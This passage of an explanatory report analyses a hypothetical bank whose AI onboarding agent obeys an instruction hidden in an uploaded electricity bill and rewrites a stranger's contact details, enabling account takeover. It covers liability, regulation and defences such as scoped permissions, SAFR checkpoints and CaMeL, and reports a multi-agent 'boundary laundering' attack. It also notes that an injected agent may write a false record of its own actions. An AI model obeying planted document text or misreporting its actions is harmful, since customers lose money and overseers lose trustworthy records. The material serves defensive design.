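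Under Citibank's *Agreement for Online Funds Transfers*, customers accept responsibility for transfers in their name "whether or not authorized", as far as the law permits and if the bank acts in good faith and follows the agreement. Where Regulation E applies, it overrides such a clause. In November 2026 Citibank added terms on customers' responsibility when they use third-party AI agents. Those terms concern software that the customer chose, not the bank's own onboarding agent.

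### Refunds in the EU and the UK

European law is simpler for the customer. The EU's second Payment Services Directive (2015) and the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, which are based on it, require a bank to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, unless the bank suspects the customer of fraud and reports this to the authorities.

| | US, Regulation E | EU | UK |
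|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's time to report | 60 days from the statement, to avoid liability for later thefts | 13 months from the payment | 13 months from the payment |
| Usual cap on what the customer owes | $50, or $500 after a late report | €50 | £35 |
| Effect of the customer's carelessness | None | Gross negligence removes the cap | Gross negligence removes the cap |

Even the small European caps on a customer's liability fall to zero if the customer could not have detected the loss or misuse of their credentials before the payment, or if the bank's employee or agent caused it. "Agent" here means a person or firm acting for the bank, so it doesn't obviously include an AI system. But the customer hardly needs the exception for agents, because they can't detect a change that the bank makes without telling them. EU negotiators agreed in November 2025 on a regulation to replace the directive,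 but the directive's rules apply until the new ones take effect.

In the invented bank's case, the thief makes the payment, so the older rules on unauthorised payments apply. The consumer group Which? points out that British banks must now also refund most people whom scammers persuade to send money, but that scheme covers payments customers make themselves.

### $150,000 stolen, $2 million to check

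Every figure in this example is invented. Attackers send the bank 500 applications a year with hidden instructions, 2% of them lead to a takeover, and the thief takes an average of $15,000, which lies between the British and American averages above. The yearly theft is

500 × 0.02 × $15,000 = $150,000

One of the ten victims complains, and the bank traces the theft to an electricity bill. The bank now knows that its agent follows hidden text but not how many other records are wrong. It decides to check the last 400,000 files, which is 200 days of applications. At $5 a file, enough for about ten minutes of a clerk's time at $30 an hour, the look-back costs

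400,000 × $5 = $2,000,000

This is more than 13 times the yearly theft. The cost of theft depends on how many attacks succeed, while the cost of the look-back depends on how many files the bank cannot rule out. A single success can therefore set off the whole review. In general, the look-back costs more than the theft when

files × cost per file > attempts × success rate × average loss

With the other figures unchanged, the two sides are equal at a success rate of about 27%. A bank with a weak model could exceed that. At 56.3%, the rate Ma and colleagues measured for adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini behind a filter, thieves would take $4.2 million a year if every success led to a takeover. The two sides are also equal if the bank has to check only 30,000 files, or 15 days of applications. Discovering the problem early therefore saves far more than the value of the thefts it prevents. A bank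 whose records show when the agent edited the details of someone other than the applicant might need to open only a few hundred files.

The look-back can prevent thefts if it finds altered records before thieves use them. At $5 a file and $15,000 a theft, the thefts it prevents cover its cost only if more than one file in 3,000 led to a change that a thief has yet to exploit. In the example, about five or six attacks succeed in 200 days, or one in roughly 73,000 files, and thieves have probably used most of those changes already. Theft prevention alone therefore does not justify checking every file. But a real bank would not know how many attacks had succeeded until it checked, and its supervisor might not accept an estimate.

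### Recovering the money from vendors and insurers

The customer's claim is against the bank, no matter who built the agent. The bank can try to recover its costs from the vendor, but it needs a breach of contract or a promise to cover this kind of loss. The vendor can reasonably argue that the bank knew the model could follow planted text, because model developers publish attack success rates above zero. It can also point out that the invented bank chose to connect the model to a tool that accepts any customer number. The bank's claim would be stronger if the vendor had also supplied the tool, or had promised in writing that the agent would change only the applicant's record.

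Software contracts also commonly cap the vendor's liability, often at a year's fees. If the invented bank pays its vendor $300,000 a year under such a cap, it could in principle recover the $150,000 in refunds but only a small part of the $2 million look-back. The vendor might also argue that the look-back is an indirect loss, which many contracts exclude. A bank that wants its vendor to cover the larger cost has to negotiate that before signing.

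Insurance cover depends just as much on wording. A policy that covers unauthorised access to the bank's systems may not cover a change that the bank's own agent made with valid credentials. The payout also depends on how the policy counts incidents. With a deductible of $50,000 per incident, the insurer pays nothing if it treats the ten takeovers as separate incidents of $15,000 each, but pays $100,000 if it treats them as one incident because they share a cause.

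Some insurers are starting to offer cover for AI agents. PYMNTS's *Businesses Move to Rein In AI in the Shift to Autonomous Finance* reports that AIUC raised $15 million to launch a business insuring losses from agents' failures, including erroneous financial transactions and compliance breaches. AIUC requires businesses to show documented controls before it will insure them, so a bank that lets its agent edit any record without a check may find cover hard to buy.

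## What regulators require of the institution

Refunding the stolen money settles the customer's claim against the invented bank, but regulators can still ask why the customer's record held a stranger's phone number, why the agent could edit that record at all, and when the bank found out. These questions arise from the bank's duties to keep accurate KYC records, secure customer data, supervise automated work, answer for its suppliers and report incidents on time.

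Regulators can fine a bank for breaking binding law. A supervisory expectation is a regulator's published view of good practice. Ignoring it is not in itself an offence, but examiners may consider it when they assess the bank. Voluntary guidance offers methods that a bank may choose to use. For comparison, the invented bank has customers in the United States, the EU and Singapore, though a real bank would usually serve them through separate companies.

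### Accurate KYC records

A binding US rule requires banks to collect a customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number before opening an account, and to verify the customer's identity within a reasonable time. Another binding US rule requires banks to keep customer information up to date according to risk. Singapore's Notice 626, also binding, requires banks to review the customer information they hold, particularly on high-risk customers. EU countries currently apply national laws based on a directive. From 10 July 2027, an EU regulation will require banks to update customer information at least every year for high-risk customers and at least every five years for everyone else.

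These rules do not list email addresses or phone numbers among the details that identify a person, so the change in the running example falls mainly under data-protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to take every reasonable step to correct any inaccurate personal data without delay. A falsified risk rating is more clearly a KYC failure.

Banks must generally keep KYC records for five years. EU law requires them to keep copies of identity documents, but the American rule lets them keep a description instead, such as a note that the applicant supplied an electricity bill on a certain date. A description doesn't preserve hidden text, so investigators of a prompt injection would need the file itself.

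Recent fines give some idea of the penalties a bank could face, though none of the cases involved AI agents. In July 2025 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined the digital bank Monzo £21.1 million for weak controls against financial crime. Monzo had not checked customers' addresses and had opened accounts for people who gave implausible ones, such as Buckingham Palace. It had also taken on more than 34,000 high-risk customers after the regulator told it to stop. The same month, Singapore fined nine financial institutions a total of S$27.45 million for failures linked to a large money-laundering case, including poor assessment of customers' risk.

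Monzo's fine is about 14 times the $2 million cost of the invented bank's look-back. Monzo was fined for failures that lasted for years and affected many customers, so one altered phone number would be unlikely to lead to a similar fine. An agent that gave criminals low risk ratings for a year would be a closer comparison.

### Data security and access

The GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk, covering the integrity of data as well as its confidentiality. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, adds detailed technology rules for financial firms. They must limit access to what legitimate and approved functions require.

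New York's cybersecurity regulation, Part 500, applies to firms licensed by the state's Department of Financial Services, including state-chartered banks but not national ones. These firms must limit each user's access to customer data to what the user's job requires and review that access at least once a year.

The Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) Safeguards Rule requires lenders and other non-bank financial firms to monitor authorised users and detect any "tampering with" customer information by them. That describes well what the invented bank's agent did, although the rule defines an authorised user as a person. Banks follow separate federal security standards, issued under the same statute, which require them to consider dual control and segregation of duties for employees with access to customer information, and to adopt these measures where appropriate.

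While the agent is handling one application, it needs access to at most the applicant's own record. DORA and Part 500 state the principle of limited access but do not specify whether a bank must apply it case by case. A bank could defend *update customer* on the grounds that any existing customer might apply for a second account, so over a year the agent needs to be able to reach every record. That defence is weak because the agent's job never included editing one customer's record on the basis of another person's electricity bill.

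Singapore's binding technology risk notice requires controls to protect customer information from unauthorised access or disclosure. The requirement for reasonable security against unauthorised modification comes from the country's Personal Data Protection Act. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, also sets out supervisory expectations in its technology risk guidelines. It expects institutions to give staff only the privileges they need, and to arrange access so that nobody can perform a sensitive function alone.

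Many of these texts were written with human users in mind. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), which describes practices at American brokerage firms, covers software more explicitly, listing least privilege for "human and non-human accounts" among effective practices. The report is guidance, so a firm cannot violate it as it could violate Part 500.

### Supervision of automated work

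On 17 April, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 supervisory letter under which American banks had managed the risks of their models. It also replaced a 2021 statement on models used to comply with money-laundering law. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued the same guidance.

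The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) does not cover onboarding agents, because it excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance is unenforceable, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

This guidance would cover a conventional statistical model that scored the invented bank's applicants for money-laundering risk, but not a language model that set the same rating after reading the documents. It normally wouldn't cover fixed code that checked the agent's tool calls either, because the OCC excludes rule-based software with no statistical theory behind it. Regulators can still act against unsafe practices and poor internal controls under general banking law, but the guidance won't help a bank decide how closely to supervise its agent.

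More requirements may follow. In April the three agencies announced plans to ask banks for information on their use of AI, including agents. *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a June Financial Express report based on unnamed sources, says regulators are questioning banks more closely and notes that a request for information imposes no new rules.

Brokerage firms have a more direct obligation under FINRA's Rule 3110, which requires a supervisory system reasonably designed for the firm's business. FINRA says its rules apply to AI as they do to any other technology. In its report, FINRA warns that AI agents may exceed their authority and that their multi-step reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace. It says firms may wish to consider how to monitor an agent's access, where to require human involvement, and how to track and restrict the agent's actions.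 FINRA also suggests storing prompts and outputs and recording the model version used.

These are suggestions, and Ruppert confirms that FINRA's later observations on agents create no new requirements. FINRA has since published its report for 2027. In *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, Almazora (2026) writes that the regulator wants firms to tighten their controls on AI and defences against fraud. It also flags account takeovers as a compliance risk.

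The EU's AI Act is binding, but its most demanding duties, which concern "high-risk" systems, don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems listed in the Act's Annex III, the list that matters most to banks. Other high-risk systems have until 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

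Even then, the duties may not cover an onboarding agent. Annex III includes systems that assess whether individuals are creditworthy, but it doesn't list KYC checks, and it exempts biometric tools that only confirm that people are who they claim to be. If the invented bank's agent also decided whether to give an applicant an overdraft, it would probably be high-risk. The bank would then need competent people to oversee it and would have to keep its logs for at least six months. The developer would have to make the system resilient against outsiders who try to alter its use or outputs, which is as close as the Act comes to requiring a defence against prompt injection.

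The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation may matter more. From July 2027 it will allow banks to use AI in customer checks only if there is "meaningful human intervention" in decisions such as accepting or refusing a customer and increasing or reducing the depth of checks. The invented bank's agent sets risk ratings alone, and the ratings determine the depth of checks, so the bank would have to involve a person in that step. The requirement doesn't cover correcting a phone number, so a bank could comply fully and still let its agent replace an unrelated customer's contact details without human review.

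Singapore has gone furthest in setting out what it expects of financial institutions that use AI. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026, and they take effect on 7 October 2027. Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, reports that institutions should meet Sections 3 and 4 from that date and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the first phase covers oversight and risk management systems, and the second covers controls over an AI system's life cycle and the institution's capability to run it.

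Singapore's guidelines cover every financial institution and all forms of AI, including agents, so they apply to an onboarding agent, which the American text does not cover. They are supervisory expectations, and institutions may apply them in proportion to their risks. According to Techgoondu's *Singapore proposes AI oversight, risk management guidelines for financial sector* (2025), the consultation paper named prompt injection as a risk and proposed a single 12-month transition. The final version gives institutions 24 months for life-cycle controls, the part most likely to affect how a bank tests and monitors its agent.

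Singapore's banks also have detailed voluntary guidance. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* describes a handbook that the country's banking association published in March 2026. The handbook includes a tool that shows at which stage of a system's life to apply each safeguard. One of its two case studies covers extracting and summarising documents, which is part of an onboarding agent's job. The other covers writing code, and neither deals with an agent that edits customer records.

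### Agents from outside suppliers

Under DORA, a bank in the EU that buys its agent from a supplier remains fully responsible for complying with the law. Its contract must require the supplier to help when an incident involves the service. If the agent supports a critical or important function, the bank must also have the right to inspect and audit the supplier.

Joint supervisory guidance from 2023 similarly states that American banks' use of third parties does not reduce their responsibility. Part 500 and the Safeguards Rule go further and require the firms they bind to oversee suppliers that handle customer data. Singapore's new AI guidelines make institutions accountable for AI that third parties develop, operate or provide, as CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports.

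FINRA recommends that firms review the default settings of a supplier's tools and adjust them to their needs. Such a review might have revealed that *update customer* at the invented bank accepted any customer number.

The Consumer Bankers Association, an American lobby group, has complained that confidentiality rules make it harder for banks to respond to examiners. In a letter to the federal government, *CBA Comment on Docket OSTP TECH 2025 0067* (2025), it asked that banks be allowed to share supervisory information with suppliers where necessary to answer examiners' requests. The request is reasonable when only the supplier can explain how its agent works. It would be less persuasive from the invented bank, which chose to give the agent its write tool and can explain that decision itself.

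A supplier may also be the first to notice a problem. Under the GDPR, a supplier that processes personal data for a bank must report a breach to the bank without undue delay. American law requires suppliers to notify banks of incidents that materially disrupt or degrade their services for four hours or more. An agent that saves false phone numbers without any visible fault does not disrupt or degrade the service in that sense, so an American bank that wants to be told about such incidents should require it in the contract.

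### An altered record as a data breach

The GDPR's definition of a personal data breach includes a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful alteration of personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which represents the EU's data-protection authorities, calls this an integrity breach. When the invented bank's agent replaces the stranger's email address and phone number, it causes an integrity breach even if no information about the stranger has left the bank.

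The bank must report the breach to the data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If the risk is high, the bank must also tell the customer without undue delay. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports to the authority only when the risk is high.

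The Board's guidelines on breach notification include a case close to the running example, except that the caller deceived a human worker instead of an AI agent. Posing as a customer, the caller asked a telephone company's call centre to change the email address for bills. The worker followed the company's procedure and asked for the customer's tax number and postal address, which the caller knew. The company discovered the deception only when the real customer asked why the bills had stopped. The Board considered the risk high and said the company should notify both the authority and the customer. A bank would have difficulty arguing that redirecting password-reset links is less serious than redirecting telephone bills. The Board also suggested sending a confirmation request to the old contact details before making such a change.

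America's main federal incident-reporting rule for banks has a much higher threshold. Its definition of a computer-security incident includes harm to the integrity of information, but a bank must notify its regulator only if the incident has seriously disrupted its business or is reasonably likely to. Examples include cutting off a material part of its customers or threatening financial stability, neither of which would result from one false phone number.

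Under the Safeguards Rule, a firm must notify the FTC when someone acquires the unencrypted information of at least 500 consumers without those consumers' authorisation. Altering records doesn't by itself require notification, even if the agent alters thousands. A thief who later logs in to an altered account can read the customer's details, which might count as acquiring them, but the firm would have to notify the FTC only if this happened to at least 500 customers.

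### From Monday morning to Thursday

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on a Monday the bank's staff find the hidden instruction, see that the agent changed the stranger's record, and decide whether the incident meets each definition. The table shows the deadline for each first report. All the rules in it are binding.

| Latest time | Who receives the report | What triggers the duty | Does one altered record trigger it? |
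|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 10 a.m. | MAS, under its technology risk notice | Severe and widespread effect on operations, or material effect on service to customers | Probably not |
| Monday, 1 p.m. | The national financial supervisor, under DORA | A "major" incident | Possibly |
| Tuesday, 9 p.m. | The federal bank regulator | Serious disruption to the bank's business | No |
| Thursday, 9 a.m. | The data-protection authority, under the GDPR | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk | Yes |
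| Thursday, 9 a.m. | New York's regulator, under Part 500 | A cyber incident that the bank must also report to another authority, or one likely to do material harm to its operations | Probably, because of the GDPR report |
| End of Thursday | Singapore's data-protection commission | Significant harm to those affected, or at least 500 people affected | Possibly |

The DORA entry needs the most judgement. A bank must report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. An incident that affects critical services is major if it involves successful, malicious and unauthorised access that may lead to data loss. The bank could argue that the attacker never entered its systems, since the agent made the change with its own credentials. But the incident is also major if it passes two of several other thresholds, which include a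 duration of more than 24 hours and a cost of more than €100,000. A change made weeks earlier would pass the duration threshold.

One customer's $15,000 loss would not reach that threshold. The $2 million look-back might, depending on how much of it counts as ordinary staff expense. The bank could therefore reasonably classify the incident as minor on Monday, then reclassify it as major when it approves the look-back on Wednesday. It would have four hours from the reclassification to submit a first report. A second report would be due within 72 hours of the first, and a final report within a month of the second.

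If the bank had to notify MAS within an hour, MAS would also expect an analysis of the cause within 14 days. American banks must generally report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more, such as the thief's $15,000 payment, within 30 days of detecting them, or 60 if they can't identify a suspect.

The bank also has a duty under the GDPR to tell the customer. Under American supervisory guidance from 2005, banks should notify customers as soon as possible when someone has misused their sensitive information or is reasonably likely to.

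These reporting deadlines run from when the bank discovers or assesses the incident, not from when the agent saves the change. A bank that takes six months to notice the change has not missed a deadline, but it will have to explain to regulators why its monitoring didn't catch the change sooner.

### Whether agents need rules of their own

FINRA treats its existing rules as technology-neutral. New York's regulator took a similar position in an October 2024 letter on AI and cybersecurity, which explained how Part 500 applies to AI and added no requirements. The argument for this approach is that customers need accurate records and safe accounts whether a clerk, a conventional program or an agent makes the change, and that a rule written around today's agents could soon be out of date. Singapore's new guidelines also rest on broad principles. When asked about increasingly autonomous agents,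 MAS chairman Gan Kim Yong said this approach lets institutions adapt their risk management as AI evolves, Fintech News Singapore reports.

The opposing argument is that existing rules depend on assumptions about people. Ruppert points out that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees and may also lack the transparency and predictability that traditional supervision assumes. Rules that require a bank to train and supervise its staff can rely on a clerk knowing not to follow instructions written on an electricity bill. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, criticises the new American guidance for leaving bankers to work out the problems of agentic AI. The Consumer Bankers Association had asked regulators to clarify how the old model-risk guidance applied to AI, but six months later the agencies replaced it with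 guidance that excludes the newest kinds of AI.

MAS is developing more specific standards alongside its principles. Allen & Gledhill's *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* describes SAFR, a voluntary framework that defines how an agent's actions are authorised, how human oversight begins and what the institution records at each decision. Firms have applied it to uses including payments and wealth management. MAS also plans to consult the industry in 2027 on further guidance for agents.

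MAS will also develop a protocol to help institutions establish an agent's identity, authority and mandate, according to *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds* (Tan, 2026). This would help a bank deal with the personal agents that log in with customers' passwords. It would help less in the running example, because the invented bank already knows whose agent made the change and needs to find out whether anyone with authority over the record asked for it.

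Existing law is enough to hold the invented bank responsible. In the EU, the bank would have to report the breach and could hardly defend its access controls, and regulators could reach that conclusion without defining an AI agent. The law is much less useful to a bank that is still designing its system. Apart from SAFR, which is voluntary, none of these texts specifies how a bank should establish who authorised an agent's change before saving it. A short, specific standard for this check would add more than another general duty to manage AI risk, and it would be less likely to go out of date than rules about particular models.

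## Limiting what the agent is permitted to change

The invented bank could have protected the stranger's record with one check in ordinary code. When the agent calls *update customer*, the code refuses the call unless the customer number belongs to the person whose application is open. The code never reads the electricity bill, so the wording of the hidden instruction can't affect the check.

The principle of least privilege holds that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. Developers can work out those permissions from a conventional program's code, but an agent chooses its next step after reading the file, so nobody can list its actions in advance. A bank that tries to list them will include every action any case might need, which is how the invented bank ended up with a tool that can edit any record.

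A bank can avoid this by setting permissions for each case, which involves at most one existing record and a few fields. Suppose the bank has a million customers, each with the six fields described earlier. The agent's present permission covers six million values, while a permission to update one applicant's email address, phone number and postal address covers three. The agent can still choose its own steps within the case.

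OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) calls this "task-scoped authority". In its example, an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse and tries to renew it. Even if the company allows payments of that size to that vendor, signing a contract is outside the agent's task, so it should have to stop and ask.

### Six layers between the agent and the record

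A bank can start by giving each agent an identity separate from its staff and other software. EFR recommends this, along with tying each tool's permissions to a purpose. If the onboarding agent shares a login with the call centre's software, the bank cannot remove a permission from one without removing it from the other. A separate identity alone would not stop the attack in the running example, because the bank's own agent makes the tool call.

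The next layer separates tools that read from tools that write. GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, which covers agents on a platform for software developers, lets read tools run without approval by default but requires the user's approval for write and delete tools. Administrators can also deny a tool, which hides it from the agent. GitLab's default suits a programmer who has just given the agent a task. But at the invented bank, every application involves at least two writes, one to create it and one to set the risk rating, so somebody would have to approve 4,000 writes a day. The bank therefore needs finer distinctions among its write tools. It should also restrict what the agent can read, since the agent in TrendAI's passport test could leak other people's details only because it could look them up.

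The third layer, the bank's version of Hardy's capabilities, restricts the agent to the applicant's record. When a case opens, the bank's software stores the number of that record outside the model. The software then supplies the number to *Update customer*, which no longer accepts one from the model, so the model can't use the tool to change anyone else's record.

This protection depends on how the bank chooses the record. If the agent chooses it after a search, an attacker could plant a false statement that the applicant and the stranger are the same person. Fixed code should choose the record, and only after the applicant has proved a claim to it, for instance by logging in to the old account or entering a passcode sent to the phone number already on file. The impostor who applies in the name of the savings customer from 2015 would fail this check. The real customer would also fail it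 if they had lost both the old phone and the password, and would then need help from staff.

Fourth, the bank can limit which fields the agent can change and what values it can enter. An onboarding agent has good reason to update a phone number but none to raise an existing customer's payment limit. Code can also require the new phone number to match the one the applicant typed into the form. This check would stop the dishonest broker described earlier, who planted a different number in a supporting document. It would not protect the stranger, because an attacker can put the same email address and phone number in both their own form and the hidden instruction.

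The fifth layer is a limit on how long the agent's credentials last. OpenAI advises issuing short-lived credentials for a particular resource and action, and keeping them out of the text that the model reads. If the credential expires when the case closes, an instruction that remains in the agent's memory the following week can no longer change the old applicant's record, though it might still affect whichever case is open then. Expiry does not protect against instructions in the electricity bill, which the agent reads while its credential is valid. OpenAI also warns that stopping an agent may not cancel the credentials it already holds, so the bank must be able to do both.

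The last layer is the policy check, which enforces the limits on records, fields and values. It compares each proposed write with the open case and the bank's rules, and rejects any that the rules do not allow. OpenAI recommends placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. In a bank, that means at the customer database, because an agent that finds another route to the database could bypass a check inside its own software.

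Writing the same rules into the agent's instructions is easier but gives much weaker protection. Microsoft argues for fixed checks before tool calls, citing tests in which more than one in four adversarial scenarios succeeded. It concludes that a model's tendency to follow its instructions should not count as a security boundary.

### A policy for the invented bank

The table gives one possible policy for the bank's six tools.

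| Tool | What the policy allows | What it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| *Read document* | Files uploaded to the open application | Files from any other application |
| *Search customer* | A search for the applicant's own name and date of birth, which returns only "match" or "no match" | Searches for anyone else, and any details of the record found |
| *Create application* | One case per applicant, and an account once the identity and sanctions checks are on file | An account with a check missing |
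| *Update customer* | Email address, phone number and postal address in the applicant's own record, copied from the form | Any other record, field or value |
| *Set risk rating* | Low, medium or high for the open application | Ratings of other customers |
| *Send message* | An approved template, sent to the applicant | Free text, and any other recipient |

Suppose the attacker uploads the electricity bill and the model follows the hidden instruction. Its search for the stranger fails, because the policy lets it search only for the applicant. But the attacker might have obtained the stranger's customer number elsewhere and put it in the hidden text, in which case the model then tries to replace the stranger's email address.

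Most of the layers let this attempt through. The agent's identity is genuine, it may use *update customer*, its credential has not expired, and the email address is a field it may change. The new address also matches the one on the attacker's application form. The attempt fails because the tool can write only to the applicant's own record, and this applicant doesn't have one. If the attacker already has an account at the bank, the call changes only the email address on that account.

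Only the binding to the applicant protects the stranger, so a bank that has the other layers but not this one could still lose the account. The policy check enforces the binding. In the formula given earlier, this reduces the chance that nothing refuses the call from 1 to 0 for this change, provided the code has no bugs.

### A refund that cannot change its destination

EFR applies the same idea to the hypothetical refund agent described earlier. Its policy engine blocks any refund call that changes the beneficiary's IBAN (international bank account number) or exceeds a pre-approved limit. Only an agent identity with the "refund:write" permission may call the tool. The system logs every attempt and raises an alert.

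The rule works well because a refund normally goes back to whoever paid, so the agent has no legitimate reason to choose a destination. An attacker could still obtain small refunds to an account already on file, but these would be worth little to anyone except the account's owner. The invented bank cannot forbid its agent to change contact details, because correcting them is part of the agent's job. The bank has to specify whose details the agent may change, so it needs reliable information about whose case is open. EFR presents the example as an illustration and gives no test results.

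EFR also says banks should not rely on the model's reasoning alone to judge whether an action is appropriate. Google Cloud describes an "intent gate" that checks whether a proposed tool call matches the meaning of the original trusted request. In its example, a user asks an agent to read new emails each morning and "process what you can", and an email from someone else tells assistants to forward a copy of everything to an outside address.

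Checking whether an action matches the meaning of the trusted request can cover actions that nobody thought to write a rule about, but it works least well when the request is vague. If the invented bank has told its agent to correct any outdated details it comes across, changing the stranger's email address arguably matches that request. A rule that compares two customer numbers blocks the change regardless of what the request said.

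### Singapore's checkpoint

The Monetary Authority of Singapore and a group of financial and technology firms published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR) on 3 July 2026. SAFR puts a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes SAFR's four components and the "governance envelope" that connects them. The envelope is a structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence.

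The first component verifies the agent's identity against a register before anything else. The second, a controls repository, holds the institution's rules, including any mandate the customer has given. The third, the disposition engine, compares the proposed action with those rules, then denies it, escalates it to a person, lets it proceed automatically, or lets it proceed while flagging it for monitoring. The fourth, an audit log, records the decision.

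SAFR can escalate an action as well as allow or deny it. The invented bank could deny a change to a stranger's record, escalate a change to a long-standing customer's phone number, and allow a correction to a new applicant's postcode. *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) lists five factors the engine takes into account: how reversible the action is, how much money it involves, how severely it could affect the customer, how sensitive it is for regulators, and how unusual it is. Boksic's employer, Treblle, sells monitoring software and has an interest in the framework's adoption, but the article quotes the SAFR paper at length.

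Two of those factors could lead a bank to underestimate the risk of changing contact details, because a new phone number moves no money and staff can restore the old one in seconds. But the change may lead to a theft that the bank cannot reverse, so a bank using SAFR should rate a change by what it makes possible. It should also deny writes to the wrong person's record before weighing any of the factors.

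The envelope has a weakness. According to Boksic, the paper warns that a sophisticated injection could make the agent give a false but consistent account of its actions. At the invented bank, a model that follows the hidden instruction might also write in the envelope that the stranger had asked for a new email address. The checkpoint should take the applicant's identity from the bank's own session data, which the model cannot edit.

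Fintech News Singapore describes two ways to install the checkpoint. The bank can build the agent to produce an envelope before each action, or put a gateway in front of its systems to intercept calls from existing agents. A gateway can inspect the call itself as well as the agent's description of it, but it still needs information on whose application is open. Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that SAFR does not prescribe or anticipate future regulatory guidance. No public test seems to show how well SAFR withstands prompt injection.

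### Keeping the document out of the decision

A policy check blocks a bad tool call after the model has made it. Some designs also try to keep untrusted documents from influencing which calls the model makes.

One way to limit the agent's changes is to fix its plan before it opens any document. IPIGuard, one of the defences that *CapLite* (2026) compares, builds a graph of the steps a task requires and how they depend on each other, then follows it. A bank could write the plan for a standard application by hand, since its agent follows the same procedure 2,000 times a day.

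The onboarding system still has to read untrusted documents, such as electricity bills. In 2023 Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model receives only trusted instructions and decides which tools to use. A quarantined model reads the untrusted documents but has no tools, so it cannot change a record directly, even if it follows a hidden instruction.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, adds a way of tracking values. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

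1. The privileged model reads the trusted request and writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from a document, the quarantined model extracts it and the interpreter stores the answer. The privileged model never sees the answer.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
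5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code examines the call and the labels, then allows or denies it.

The labels matter because the quarantined model can still return a false value. If the program requests the postal address on the bill, planted text may cause the model to return a different one. The label shows the interpreter that this address came from an untrusted document, so a policy can prevent the program from using it where a trusted value is required.

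CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, which suits a personal assistant, but an onboarding agent's user is the applicant, who may be an attacker. The bank would have to give the privileged model only the bank's own procedure and send everything the applicant writes, including the form's comments field, to the quarantined model.

CaMeL checks a policy only when the program reaches the tool call, by which time it may have completed half the case. CaMeLoT, an extension, checks the whole program before any tool runs. It converts the program into a map of every path that it could take and tests the map against rules written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. One of its published rules allows a program to remove a user only if the user's name comes from a trusted source. An equivalent rule for the invented bank would be

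AG(call_update_customer ⇒ customer_number_trusted)

A means "on every path" and G means "at every point", so the rule requires a trusted customer number wherever the program calls *update customer*. Rules can also set the order of steps, such as requiring a sanctions search before an account opens. If a program breaks a rule, CaMeLoT sends the offending path to the privileged model with a repair request. Its map simplifies loops, so it sometimes blocks a safe program.

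### When one agent instructs another

A bank may also divide the work among several agents, as in Onboarder. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that protecting each agent with CaMeL does not protect the whole system. They built a system in which one agent gave orders, one read a database and one sent messages. They asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details on Slack, and planted an instruction in the database to email the details to an outsider.

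The first two agents correctly treated the planted text as data. The directing agent then included the summary in its order to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole order as a trusted request, so its privileged model read the planted text and added an email to the outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". They also prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about what users can ask for, any system of two or more such agents has this weakness if one of its tools returns untrusted data.

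The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each order into two parts, much like a parameterised query. The first contains the instruction, and the interpreter blocks anything from a tool's output from entering it. The second contains values that the receiving agent can use but its privileged model cannot read.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested both versions on a multi-agent form of AgentDojo, with 949 attacked tasks for each model. The table gives attack success rates.

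| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Every successful attack on CaMeL used boundary laundering. The researchers had switched off CaMeL's policies on individual tool calls, so these results reflect only its separation of plan and data.

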